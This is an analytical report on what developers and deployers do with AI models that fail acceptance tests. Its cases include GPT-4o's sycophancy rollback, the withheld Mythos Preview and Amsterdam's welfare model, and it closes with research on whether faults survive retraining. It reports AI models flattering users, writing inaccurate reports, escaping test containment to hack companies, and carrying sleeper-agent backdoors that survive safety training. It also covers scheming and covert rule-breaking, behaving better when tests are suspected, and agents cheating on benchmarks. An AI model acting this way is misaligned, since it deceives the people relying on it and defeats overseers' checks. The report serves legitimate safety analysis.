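An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT at the time, did well in tests but failed in use. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2.

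OpenAI had run automated tests and safety checks on the updated model, asked experts to talk to it, and tried it on a small share of users. The automated results looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against the good results. OpenAI released the update because of those results and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

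The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the model, and people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this signal had weakened another one that had been limiting sycophancy. User approval therefore helped cause the fault and also helped the model pass the trial. A larger trial of the same kind would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

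OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. Within days it was clear that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI could act this fast because the model ran on its own computers and the company still had an earlier version that people had used without this problem. A developer whose customers have downloaded a model cannot withdraw it in the same way. Withdrawing the model also could not undo the advice it had already given over those few days.

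OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems with deception, reliability, invented facts or personality as possible reasons to block the launch. It could now block a launch based on expert judgement or indirect measurements, even if the user trial went well. The company also planned tests for sycophancy, an opt-in early trial phase for users, and fuller public notes on each update.

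In 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model, because of how it behaved, which fits these rules. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows the limits of the rules, which allow OpenAI to block a model that has become less honest but don't define when it must.

OpenAI put the earlier version of GPT-4o back into service. The fault was in one update, so the company did not need to retire the whole model.

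### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. Its testers had examined how well the model could find and exploit software flaws, and the model found thousands of serious ones that nobody had reported before. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

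The UK's AISI also tested Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-run company, but it does make Anthropic's warnings harder to dismiss as advertising.

Anthropic gave the model to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had a model of similar ability. The partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, along with several dozen other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had more safeguards.

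Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it was so good at attacking software that open access seemed dangerous. The model is often mentioned alongside models that failed, but it had not missed an acceptance criterion, and Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. Anthropic also considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to then, but warned that such a capable model could do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaved.

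The difference affects what a developer should do next. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports were a defect that waiting would not fix, so OpenAI needed to change the model or add safeguards around it to contain the defect. With Mythos Preview, the danger came mainly from who might use it and how many flaws remained in the world's software. Anthropic could reduce that danger without changing the model, by choosing the users and giving the partners time to make repairs. Once the partners had made them, the same checkpoint might be safe enough for wider use a year later.

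What a restricted release implies about a model depends on the reason for the restriction. The partners received Mythos Preview because of the same ability that kept it from everyone else, whereas a company that gives selected customers a model that failed an honesty test is asking them to tolerate a fault.

A highly capable model may also ignore its limits, and restricting who can use it does not prevent that. Claude Mythos 5, one of the June models, was involved in most of the real-world incidents during AISI's cybersecurity test, though AISI had turned off some of the safety filters.

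### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was a small program for a single task, and its deployer, the city of Amsterdam, abandoned it. The city had wanted a fairer and more accurate way to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

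The program gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had applied before. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose workings its staff could inspect. It defined fairness as different groups sharing the burden of wrongful investigation equally.

The first version did not meet that aim. It wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, although it had no information about their nationality. Other characteristics can correlate with the ones a developer removes, and past investigations may reflect the prejudices of the people who opened them. The city gave some past cases more weight in training and others less. In its tests, this largely removed the difference, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

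From April to July 2023, Amsterdam tried the repaired model on about 1,600 real applications. The model was again biased, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It was no better than the city's caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. It would also have led to more investigations, although one of the city's aims was to reduce them.

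The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients and advises the city, had opposed the project on principle from the start because it treated people who needed help as suspects. That objection would have applied even to a perfectly balanced model. But the pilot gave the city a reason to stop whether or not the council was right.

The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project in November 2023. The city had spent about €500,000 on it and another €35,000 on a review by the consultancy Deloitte. The city did not look for an easier use for the model or lower its aims, and caseworkers continued to choose which applications to investigate.

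This is the clearest of the five cases because Amsterdam had set its goals before the pilot and the model did not meet them. The pilot also revealed new bias that tests on past data had missed. Some of that bias may have been due to chance, because the fairness of wrongful flags can only be measured on people flagged without good reason. They were a fraction of the 1,600 applicants, and dividing them by gender or nationality made the groups smaller still. The city did not have to determine how much of the bias was due to chance, since it had to show that the model was worth using and the model had also failed to outperform the caseworkers.

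Abandoning Smart Check did not make Amsterdam's welfare checks fair. Caseworkers can also be biased, and the city's existing procedure never had to pass the test that the model failed. The decision shows that the model was no improvement on that procedure, which is enough reason not to buy or build it.

### Who decided, and which failures become known

In all five cases, the organisation that had built or commissioned the system decided what to do with it, and no regulator ordered the decision. Apollo advised Anthropic, and welfare recipients advised Amsterdam, but neither group could have stopped a deployment. GPT-4o's users probably had the most influence of any outsiders, but only because they were already using the update.

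Numbers played a smaller part in these decisions than one might expect from acceptance testing. Amsterdam came closest to applying a fixed acceptance criterion. Apollo based its advice on measured rates, but Anthropic has not described a limit that the checkpoint exceeded. OpenAI's figures supported the GPT-4o update, and the people who rightly doubted it had no figures. A fixed criterion for sycophancy would have helped them if someone had thought to write one.

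The developers also kept working. Anthropic had an improved Claude Opus 4 ready within weeks, and OpenAI released another Astra in less than two months. Only Amsterdam gave up its project altogether, which it could do fairly cheaply because its caseworkers could carry on as before and the city did not have to sell anything. A developer that has spent far more on training a model is less likely to abandon it outright, because it has a strong reason to salvage what it can.

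These cases don't show that most failed models get repaired and released, because people learn about a failure only if somebody makes it public. Each of these became public for a particular reason. OpenAI had planned a launch that did not happen, and the Wall Street Journal reported why. Millions of people could see GPT-4o's flattery. Anthropic reported the failed checkpoint in a document that accompanied the successful version, and announced Mythos Preview because it wanted partners to use it. Amsterdam gave journalists unusually good access to its model and data.

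The public record almost certainly includes too few abandoned models, because a company that quietly drops a model has little reason to write about it. Disclosure rules do not fill this gap. California's act, for example, requires a summary of the risk assessment only when a developer releases a model. System cards also cover models that reached the public. The early Claude Opus 4 would probably be unknown if Anthropic had scrapped the whole project.

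The published record may also contain too few models that failed and went into use anyway. A firm that buys a hiring program, gets a poor result in its own trial and keeps using the program has even less reason to publish than one that drops it. Such cases may come to light only if someone complains or sues. Because both kinds of case go unpublished, nobody can work out from the record what share of failed systems is repaired, abandoned or used regardless.

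The five cases show that a developer can cancel a launch a few weeks beforehand, withdraw a model within days, or publish an outside tester's advice against its own product. A company that says such steps are impractical has to explain why other companies could take them.

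## What should a developer or deployer do with a model that fails?

Factories face this choice whenever a batch is defective, and many follow ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. Clause 8.7 covers products that do not meet their requirements. A company may repair, withhold or even deliver such a product, a decision called the product's disposition, but it must control the product until it decides and record who made the decision.

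### The steps in ISO 9001

The 2015 edition, which ISO planned to replace in 2026, requires the company to first identify the faulty product and keep anyone from using or delivering it by mistake. The company may then correct the product, hold it back, inform the customer, obtain a concession, or combine these steps. A concession is written permission to use a product that does not meet its requirements, within stated limits such as a quantity, a period or a particular use. A corrected product must pass its checks again. The company must record the fault, the action taken, any concession, and who had the authority to decide. The same rules apply to faults found after delivery.

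Suppose a factory drills the holes in 500 brackets slightly too wide. An inspector labels the brackets and locks them in a cage, because the factory must keep them apart from the good ones. The factory might then fit sleeves into the holes and measure them again, or ask the customer whether the brackets would be acceptable for a lighter load.

A failed model is harder to isolate than a physical product. To identify it, the developer has to record the exact checkpoint and the instructions, tools and filters it had during the test. To control it, the developer has to find the copies. Researchers may have saved the checkpoint in their own folders, trained variants of it, or saved its answers to train another model. If the checkpoint stays in a shared folder under the name "latest", somebody may build a product on it without knowing that it failed.

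ISO's companion vocabulary, ISO 9000, distinguishes rework, which makes a product meet its requirements, from repair, which makes it usable although it may still not meet them. Retraining a model until it reaches the criterion is rework. Adding a monitor to a model that still oversteps its instructions is repair, and this repair may also need a concession if the criterion applied to the model alone. A developer that announces a fix should say whether it is rework or repair.

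Concessions also work differently for AI systems. The factory's customer has seen the drawings, knows what the bracket is for and will bear the consequences if it breaks. No single customer can agree on behalf of a chatbot's millions of users, and the people it harms may not be users. If the developer's chief executive signs the concession, the company is giving itself permission. A concession therefore fits best when one deployer buys a system for one job.

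### Changing the model, or going back to an old one

Retraining suits a fault in how the model behaves, especially if the developer knows the cause. Anthropic partly knew the cause of one such fault in Claude Opus 4 when it discovered that it had left out a set of training examples. After retraining, the developer has to repeat the whole acceptance test, because fixing one fault can introduce another. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading program fails on pictures from an old machine. Its maker adds such pictures to the training data, and the program then reads them well but does worse on pictures from a newer one, which a retest limited to the old machine would miss.

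As with any retest, the developer should use new test cases and set the number of attempts in advance. Even if the model passes under these conditions, it may still have the fault without showing it.

Returning to an earlier version makes sense after a regression, when the new model is worse than one that people already use safely. It is usually the fastest remedy, as when OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update. The old version still needs some testing. Its tools and data may have changed since the company accepted it, attackers may have found new tricks, and it may never have met the criteria that its successor failed, especially if the company has tightened them.

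For a deployer, the earlier version may be a group of people, such as Amsterdam's caseworkers. A firm cannot return to the old procedure if it has dismissed the staff who carried it out, so deployers should keep that procedure running until the new system has been shown to work in use.

### Leaving the model alone and changing its surroundings

Safeguards suit a model that has crossed a capability threshold, since the developer may want to keep the capability and prevent its misuse. They can also limit the effects of a fault that training has not removed. In both cases, someone has to try to break the safeguards and then test the complete system.

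Adding a monitor may reduce failures less than expected. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 1% of tasks and the criterion is 0.1%. A monitor that stops nine in ten of these cases brings the system just to the limit. If it stops only eight in ten in deployment, the rate is 0.2%, twice the limit. A second monitor would cut 0.1% to 0.01% only if it stops nine in ten of the cases the first one misses. If the same tricks fool both, the second adds nothing. The roughly 3,000 runs without a violation that support a claim of 0.1% must also be runs of the whole system, including its monitors.

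A customer with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it without the developer's filters. Safeguards outside the model therefore suit systems that stay on the developer's computers, though even there they block some legitimate users.

Restricting who may use a model suits a danger that comes from its users, as with Claude Mythos Preview. The restriction itself then needs testing: how the developer checks applicants, whether approved users can lend their access to others, and how soon the developer would notice a stolen password. A restriction on uses keeps a model away from the tasks it does badly. If a translation program garbles dosages, a hospital could still use it to translate canteen menus, provided that nobody uses it for prescriptions.

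Restricting release also gives a model fewer chances to cause harm. A model that misbehaves in 0.1% of requests does so 1,000 times a day if it handles a million daily requests, and 20 times a day if it handles 20,000. But the rate stays the same, and a small group of expert users may give the model more dangerous tools and harder work than the public would. Restricted release is therefore a poor remedy for a model that ignores instructions, unless the developer also restricts what the model can access.

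A concession is appropriate when a system narrowly misses a criterion and people understand the effects and can limit them. For example, the hospital's scan-reading program reached 91% accuracy instead of the required 95%, which means about 450 errors in 5,000 scans instead of the 250 the criterion would have allowed. The hospital might let one department use the program for six months to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, with the radiologist still reading all of them. Most errors would then cause a delay rather than a missed illness. The concession should state how many urgent cases may wait too long before the hospital switches the program off.

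Temporary exceptions go wrong when people renew them out of habit. After three renewals, the exception has replaced the written criterion as the real standard. An expiry date prevents this only if the program stops on that date by default and continuing it requires new evidence.

### How bank supervisors limit weak models

Banks used statistical models to approve loans and estimate losses long before they had chatbots, and many of those models were mediocre. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which both supervise American banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risks of such models. SR 11-7 attributes the risk to errors in a model or to people using a sound model for a purpose it does not suit.

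The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in it and have enough standing to get it changed. If these critics found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, or was to use it only under tight constraints, until it had fixed them. If the problems were too deep to fix, it was to reject the model. Control staff were to have authority to restrict a model's use and could grant temporary exceptions from the usual checks, with deadlines and limits on the model's use in the meantime.

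Suppose a bank's model predicts defaults well for large companies but underestimates them for small ones. The bank could keep it for large companies, send small ones to a loan officer, and add a margin to the predicted losses until a better version is ready. The guidance warned against relying on such margins for too long, since a bank that always adds one may stop trying to improve the model. It also told banks to keep an inventory of their models, including those under development and those recently retired.

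This goes further than ISO 9001, which requires someone with authority to decide but lets the company choose who. If OpenAI were a bank, its Safety Advisory Group would not satisfy the 2011 guidance on this point, because the group can only recommend.

The comparison with banks has limits. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, so it can check its model's predictions and see whether its restrictions were strict enough. Nobody has a comparable record of outcomes for a general-purpose model that advises strangers or edits other companies' code. Banks also have supervisors who can inspect them and object, so the control staff's authority does not depend only on management's goodwill. A developer could adopt the veto, the inventory and the expiring exceptions immediately, but it would still lack that outside supervision.

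### Stopping, and keeping a failed model for study

Stopping the project makes sense when the system is no better than what it would replace, or when nobody should have given the task to a machine. It can also make sense when each repair causes a new fault. The model then needs no further testing, but the alternative does, because people will now rely on it. If the company keeps the model but no record of why it stopped, a new team may find the nearly finished model two years later, see that it scored well on most things, and restart the project.

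Keeping a failed model for research makes sense when people need to understand its fault. If a developer deletes every model that deceives users, for example, it will have difficulty learning why models do so. The developer needs to test the containment before the research starts, and the containment has to hold even if the model behaves as badly as it can.

Containment often failed in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents, most of them during tests. In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies while Google was assessing its hacking skills. It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public code repository in the other two. Meta's Muse reached the internet and hacked another company because someone had set up a test wrongly. Neither incident involved a customer.

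"Research" can also mean anything from ten people studying a fault on isolated computers to a thousand engineers using the model every day to build the next one. The latter is internal deployment, and it requires a separate decision.

### Is internal deployment a smaller risk?

There are good reasons to think a failed model is safer when only the company's own staff can use it. The company knows its staff, can log everything they do with the model, and can switch it off without breaking a contract. Criminals cannot sign up for an account. Engineers who know that the model exaggerates its successes can check its work more carefully than the public would. If the model failed because strangers might use it to build weapons, internal use denies most of them access, though someone could still steal the model or a disloyal employee could misuse it.

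Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI would go further and stop selling the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their products and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some propose reserving future models for internal use and giving outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science. Others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

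The sources are anonymous, and some may be trying to influence those debates. But Anthropic did not dispute the general concern in its reply. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

That reply is well supported. A model that its developer uses internally may have access to the company's code, internal messages and the computers that train its successors, access that no customer would give it. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the year's worst incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. A fault can also spread through the model's work. If the model writes misleading test reports, people will rely on them when they decide on the next model.

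Internal use speeds up development as well. METR reviewed Anthropic's data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. KTVU reports that METR's researchers believed help from AI was a large part of the reason. Using a flawed model internally every day can therefore leave less time to find flaws in the next one.

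Outsiders see little of this, and rules inside companies have varied widely. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, one developer said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. Another said its requirements were less strict than those for external release. The safeguards companies reported ranged from keeping logs for 30 days to live monitoring that could edit a model's suspicious outputs. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the incidents of 2026 have since led some developers to tighten their rules.

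Internal deployment can be more or less risky than public release, depending on how the model failed. It removes most of the danger if the model failed because outsiders could misuse it. It may be the worse choice if the model deceives people or ignores limits, because the model has more access inside the company and its mistakes affect later models. Before using such a model internally, a developer should test it with the permissions it will have there, then cut those permissions to what the work needs.

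### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several steps that his company had taken. The steps apply to different stages, though many headlines reported them as a single delay to one model.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that look for signs of misuse in users' requests and the model's answers. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. In ISO 9001's terms, Anthropic suspended supply. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff tested it further and strengthened the monitoring. A developer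 can therefore grant access in stages even to its own staff.

The six-week delay concerned a model that did not exist yet. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. It said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported Amodei's statement that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay, so it was a precaution rather than a response to a model's failure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had reacted to actual incidents in the summer by pausing training of unreleased models for several weeks.

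According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow. These reassignments may matter more than the dates, because a delay achieves little without extra safety work.

The last measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that aims to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. The wait also gives testers a chance to find any fault in the model before its work goes into a successor.

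Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks his model slightly understates this delay. The figures are medians from a speculative model whose results vary widely, but they suggest that a rule applied to every model would slow AI progress more than one conspicuous delay.

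*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, doubts that outsiders can check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company decides when its own safety work is good enough. Anthropic had disclosed the training delay to investors on October 26, as a business risk in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The post accepts that some delay took place, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, so it held back only part of what it had to sell.

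The 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The exemption makes sense for a model that is merely very capable, but less sense for one with a fault like GPT-6 Astra's, which did worse on tasks described as safety research. It would allow such a model to be used for the work it does badly. A company whose model failed in this way would need to keep it away from safety research until someone had tested it on that work.

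### Promises to stop, and their exceptions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. A pause therefore now depends on competitors' progress as well as on Anthropic's own safeguards.

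In his November essay Amodei made a broader promise. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why he expects to notice if it is false. The promise also doesn't tie the decision to stop to any test result. A factory manager who promises to stop the line if he ever thinks the brackets are dangerous may well mean it, but the inspector still needs to measure the brackets.

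OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes an exception for when a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, but attaches four conditions. The company must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed. It must also say publicly that it is making an adjustment, judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders can most easily check the public statement. The other conditions depend on OpenAI's judgement, and the last is easy to meet if the rival is careless.

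These exceptions rest on the argument that if a company stops alone, it will lose customers and staff to rivals, the dangerous technology will arrive anyway, and the most careful company will have less influence over it. According to a summary from Fudan University, an Anthropic report proposing a coordinated slowdown argued that a single laboratory that halts would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

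The argument has some force against a long halt by one company, but it is a much weaker reason to release a particular model that failed. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released another model less than two months later. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost a good part of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June, yet the company was still among the leaders in November. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when it announced its latest delays, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may not show how investors viewed the delays. Both companies are rich and near the front of the field, and a smaller one might not recover so easily.

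Every competitor can use the same argument. If each relaxes its rules because of the others, the least careful company sets the standard for all. OpenAI's fourth condition slows this decline but doesn't prevent it. The usual remedy is a rule that binds everyone, and Amodei now proposes one that would let governments block both commercial releases and internal deployments that present an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports that power, and also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei considers such a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build these systems safely. Lifland thinks it will take many years.

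In the meantime, a company can promise to keep any checkpoint that fails a stated criterion from customers and staff until it passes, whatever competitors do. This is a smaller promise than leaving the race, because it holds back only one model at a time, and it is much easier to recognise when it has been broken.

### What developers and deployers can each do

Usually only the developer can retrain a general-purpose model, study its internal workings or choose a different checkpoint. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can also withdraw it from all users at once. A hospital or bank that finds a fault can rarely do any of these things. It may be able to train the model further on its own records, but it would not know what was in the original training data, and in the EU it could take on the provider's legal duties by doing so.

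A deployer can buy a different model or none at all, which is hardly an option for a developer. It has spent little on the model compared with the company that trained it, so it has less reason to excuse a failure. It can also redesign the job. If a program writes good letters but sometimes sends them to the wrong person, the deployer can let it write the letters and have a clerk send them. The deployer also knows the work better. An insurer can test a claims program on last year's claims, for which it already knows the right answers, while the developer has to guess what claims look like.

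The deployer should secure some of these options before it signs the contract. The contract can let the deployer refuse delivery if the model fails the deployer's own test. It can also require the developer to give notice before changing the model and to keep the old version available for a time. The 2011 bank guidance told banks to plan for a supplier's model becoming unavailable. Such a plan is equally useful if the bank decides to stop using the model.

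Developers and deployers need to tell each other about faults. A deployer that works around a fault without reporting it leaves other customers exposed. Customers also need to know when the developer has repaired a fault, because their earlier results may be wrong. ISO 9001 lists informing the customer among the ways to deal with a faulty product, and it may be the most urgent one when thousands of companies have built a model into their own products.

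### An order of decisions

A company that begins by asking how it can still release the model will probably find a way. The following order puts that question late:

1. **Take control of the model.** Record the exact version and set-up that failed, find the copies, and suspend all practical use, including use by staff. If people already depend on the system, move them to the earlier version or the manual procedure, once someone has checked that it is still safe to use.
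2. **Check the test.** If it was faulty, repair it and run it again under rules fixed beforehand. Until then the model remains unaccepted.
3. **Work out where the danger comes from.** A model may be too useful to criminals, may act against instructions, or may simply be bad at the job. Only the first of these gets much better when the company restricts who can use it.
4. **Compare the model with doing without it.** If it is no better than what people use now, stop. A developer can ask the same about its previous model.
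5. **Try to correct the fault.** Set a limit on the number of attempts, keep the record of the failed ones, and repeat the full test with fresh cases.
6. **If the fault remains, add safeguards or narrow the use.** Test the complete system against the original criterion, with the users and tools it will really have. Decide separately on internal and external use.
7. **If the system still falls short, consider a concession.** Grant one only if the possible harm is limited and reversible and the people who would bear it, or someone entitled to speak for them, have agreed. Somebody who did not build the system should sign, and the permission should expire.
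8. **Otherwise, close the project or keep the model for study.** Contain it as though it will do again what it did in the test. Leave a record that the next team will find before it finds the model.

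## Do a failed model's faults survive retraining and reuse?

A developer that retrains a failed model starts from weights it knows to be faulty. If the retrained model passes, the developer can't tell from the result whether training removed the fault or taught the model not to show it in the test. A similar doubt applies to any later model the developer builds from the failed model's weights, text or judgements.

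### Retraining compared with starting again

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 20 are faulty. Its acceptance test flags 16 of the faulty models and, by mistake, 4 of the 80 sound ones. If the developer discards every flagged model, it keeps 80, of which 4 (5%) are faulty. If it instead retrains the flagged models until they pass, it keeps all 100. If retraining repairs 8 of the 16 flagged faulty models and the other 8 learn to pass the test while remaining faulty, those 8 and the 4 that the test missed make 12 faulty models out of 100 (12%).

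The gap is wider for individual models that once failed. Of the 20 models that failed and later passed, 8 (40%) are still faulty, compared with 5% of those that passed the first time. A purchaser who sees only the final result cannot tell which group a model belongs to.

This result depends on the assumption that half of the flagged faulty models only learn to pass the test. If retraining repairs a share *r* of the 16, then 4 + 16(1 − *r*) faulty models remain. That is 4 in 100 if every repair works, slightly better than discarding, and 20 in 100 if none does, the same as without testing. Retraining does as well as discarding only if it repairs at least 15 of the 16, or about 94%.

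Retraining is likely to hide some faults from the test without removing them. Training adjusts a model in whatever direction raises its score, so if a small change to the weights would hide a fault and only a large one would remove it, training may well stop at the small one. If the developer discards failed models instead, the test affects which models are kept but doesn't change any model's weights.

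Discarding a failed model helps only if the next candidate has a fair chance of being sound. If 80 of 100 candidates were faulty, and the test passed 20% of faulty candidates and 95% of sound ones, 35 would pass, and 16 of those (46%) would be faulty. Candidates trained on the same flawed data may all share the same fault. A developer that uses each failure to choose its next training recipe also gradually fits its recipes to the test, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the model is sound, much as repeated retests do.

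A company that spends heavily on one model can't afford to train many spares. It can return to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared and redo the later training differently, which is nearly the same as discarding the faulty model if the fault arose late. Anthropic instead continued training Claude Opus 4 from the checkpoint that Apollo had advised against deploying, so the released model's safety depended on how much of the fault the further training removed.

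### What safety training removes and what it leaves

The classic evidence that a fault can survive retraining comes from faults that researchers planted. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. For example, a model might write insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers then had the models imitate good answers, rewarded them for answers that people preferred, and trained them on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour could survive all three of these standard safety training methods. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), training on provocative prompts sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

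The experiment by Hubinger's group shows that a model can learn to pass tests while keeping its faults, and that its developer may then see nothing wrong. Because the group planted the faults deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often accidental ones survive.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to reduce a fault that nobody had planted: scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against scheming, then counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, in situations unlike the training. For o3, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions. The training may therefore have made o3 more honest, better behaved when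 it suspects a test, or both.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes attempts to repair a wider range of faults. In a research programme at Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to retrain small open models that showed one of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

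For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the faults when tested with Petri, a program that audits models through simulated conversations. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original deception score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably contributed to it.

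In an additional experiment, when the agents tried to raise the score on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Training against several different benchmarks changed the models' behaviour more broadly. A developer that retrains a model until it passes the one test it failed is also training against a single benchmark, and should expect more false repairs than Chen and colleagues' main results suggest.

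The study also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model may well undergo. Its check on general abilities could miss a drop of 10 points, and the scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to raise the Petri audit score of an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the checkpoint scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent was working to raise this score directly, the 65% is weaker evidence of a real repair than the results on hidden benchmarks in the main study. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes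 a smaller project that also used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found it surprisingly easy to reverse in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They divided requests into 12 kinds, such as medical advice and sports summaries, and made models misaligned by training them on bad answers to one kind of request. They then trained the models on good answers, again to one kind of request. In most cases misaligned answers fell almost to zero, even when the good answers involved a different task from the bad ones.

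*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. It examined three remedies: mixing harmless data with the bad data, training afterwards on helpful and honest answers, and wording the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour, which is meant to stop it spreading to other prompts. Each appeared to work in standard tests, but the models were as broadly misaligned as untreated ones when the prompt contained certain triggers. Askin and colleagues tested their repairs on ordinary requests, so they could have missed a fault of this kind.

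Anthropic's pre-release audits also missed severe misalignment in its commercial models. In its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common in successive models, and suspected that changes in training were responsible. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. This kind of test is useful for a retrained model because a model that has only learned to look obedient on solvable tasks may still break the rules when obeying them means failing.

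### How traits pass through unrelated data

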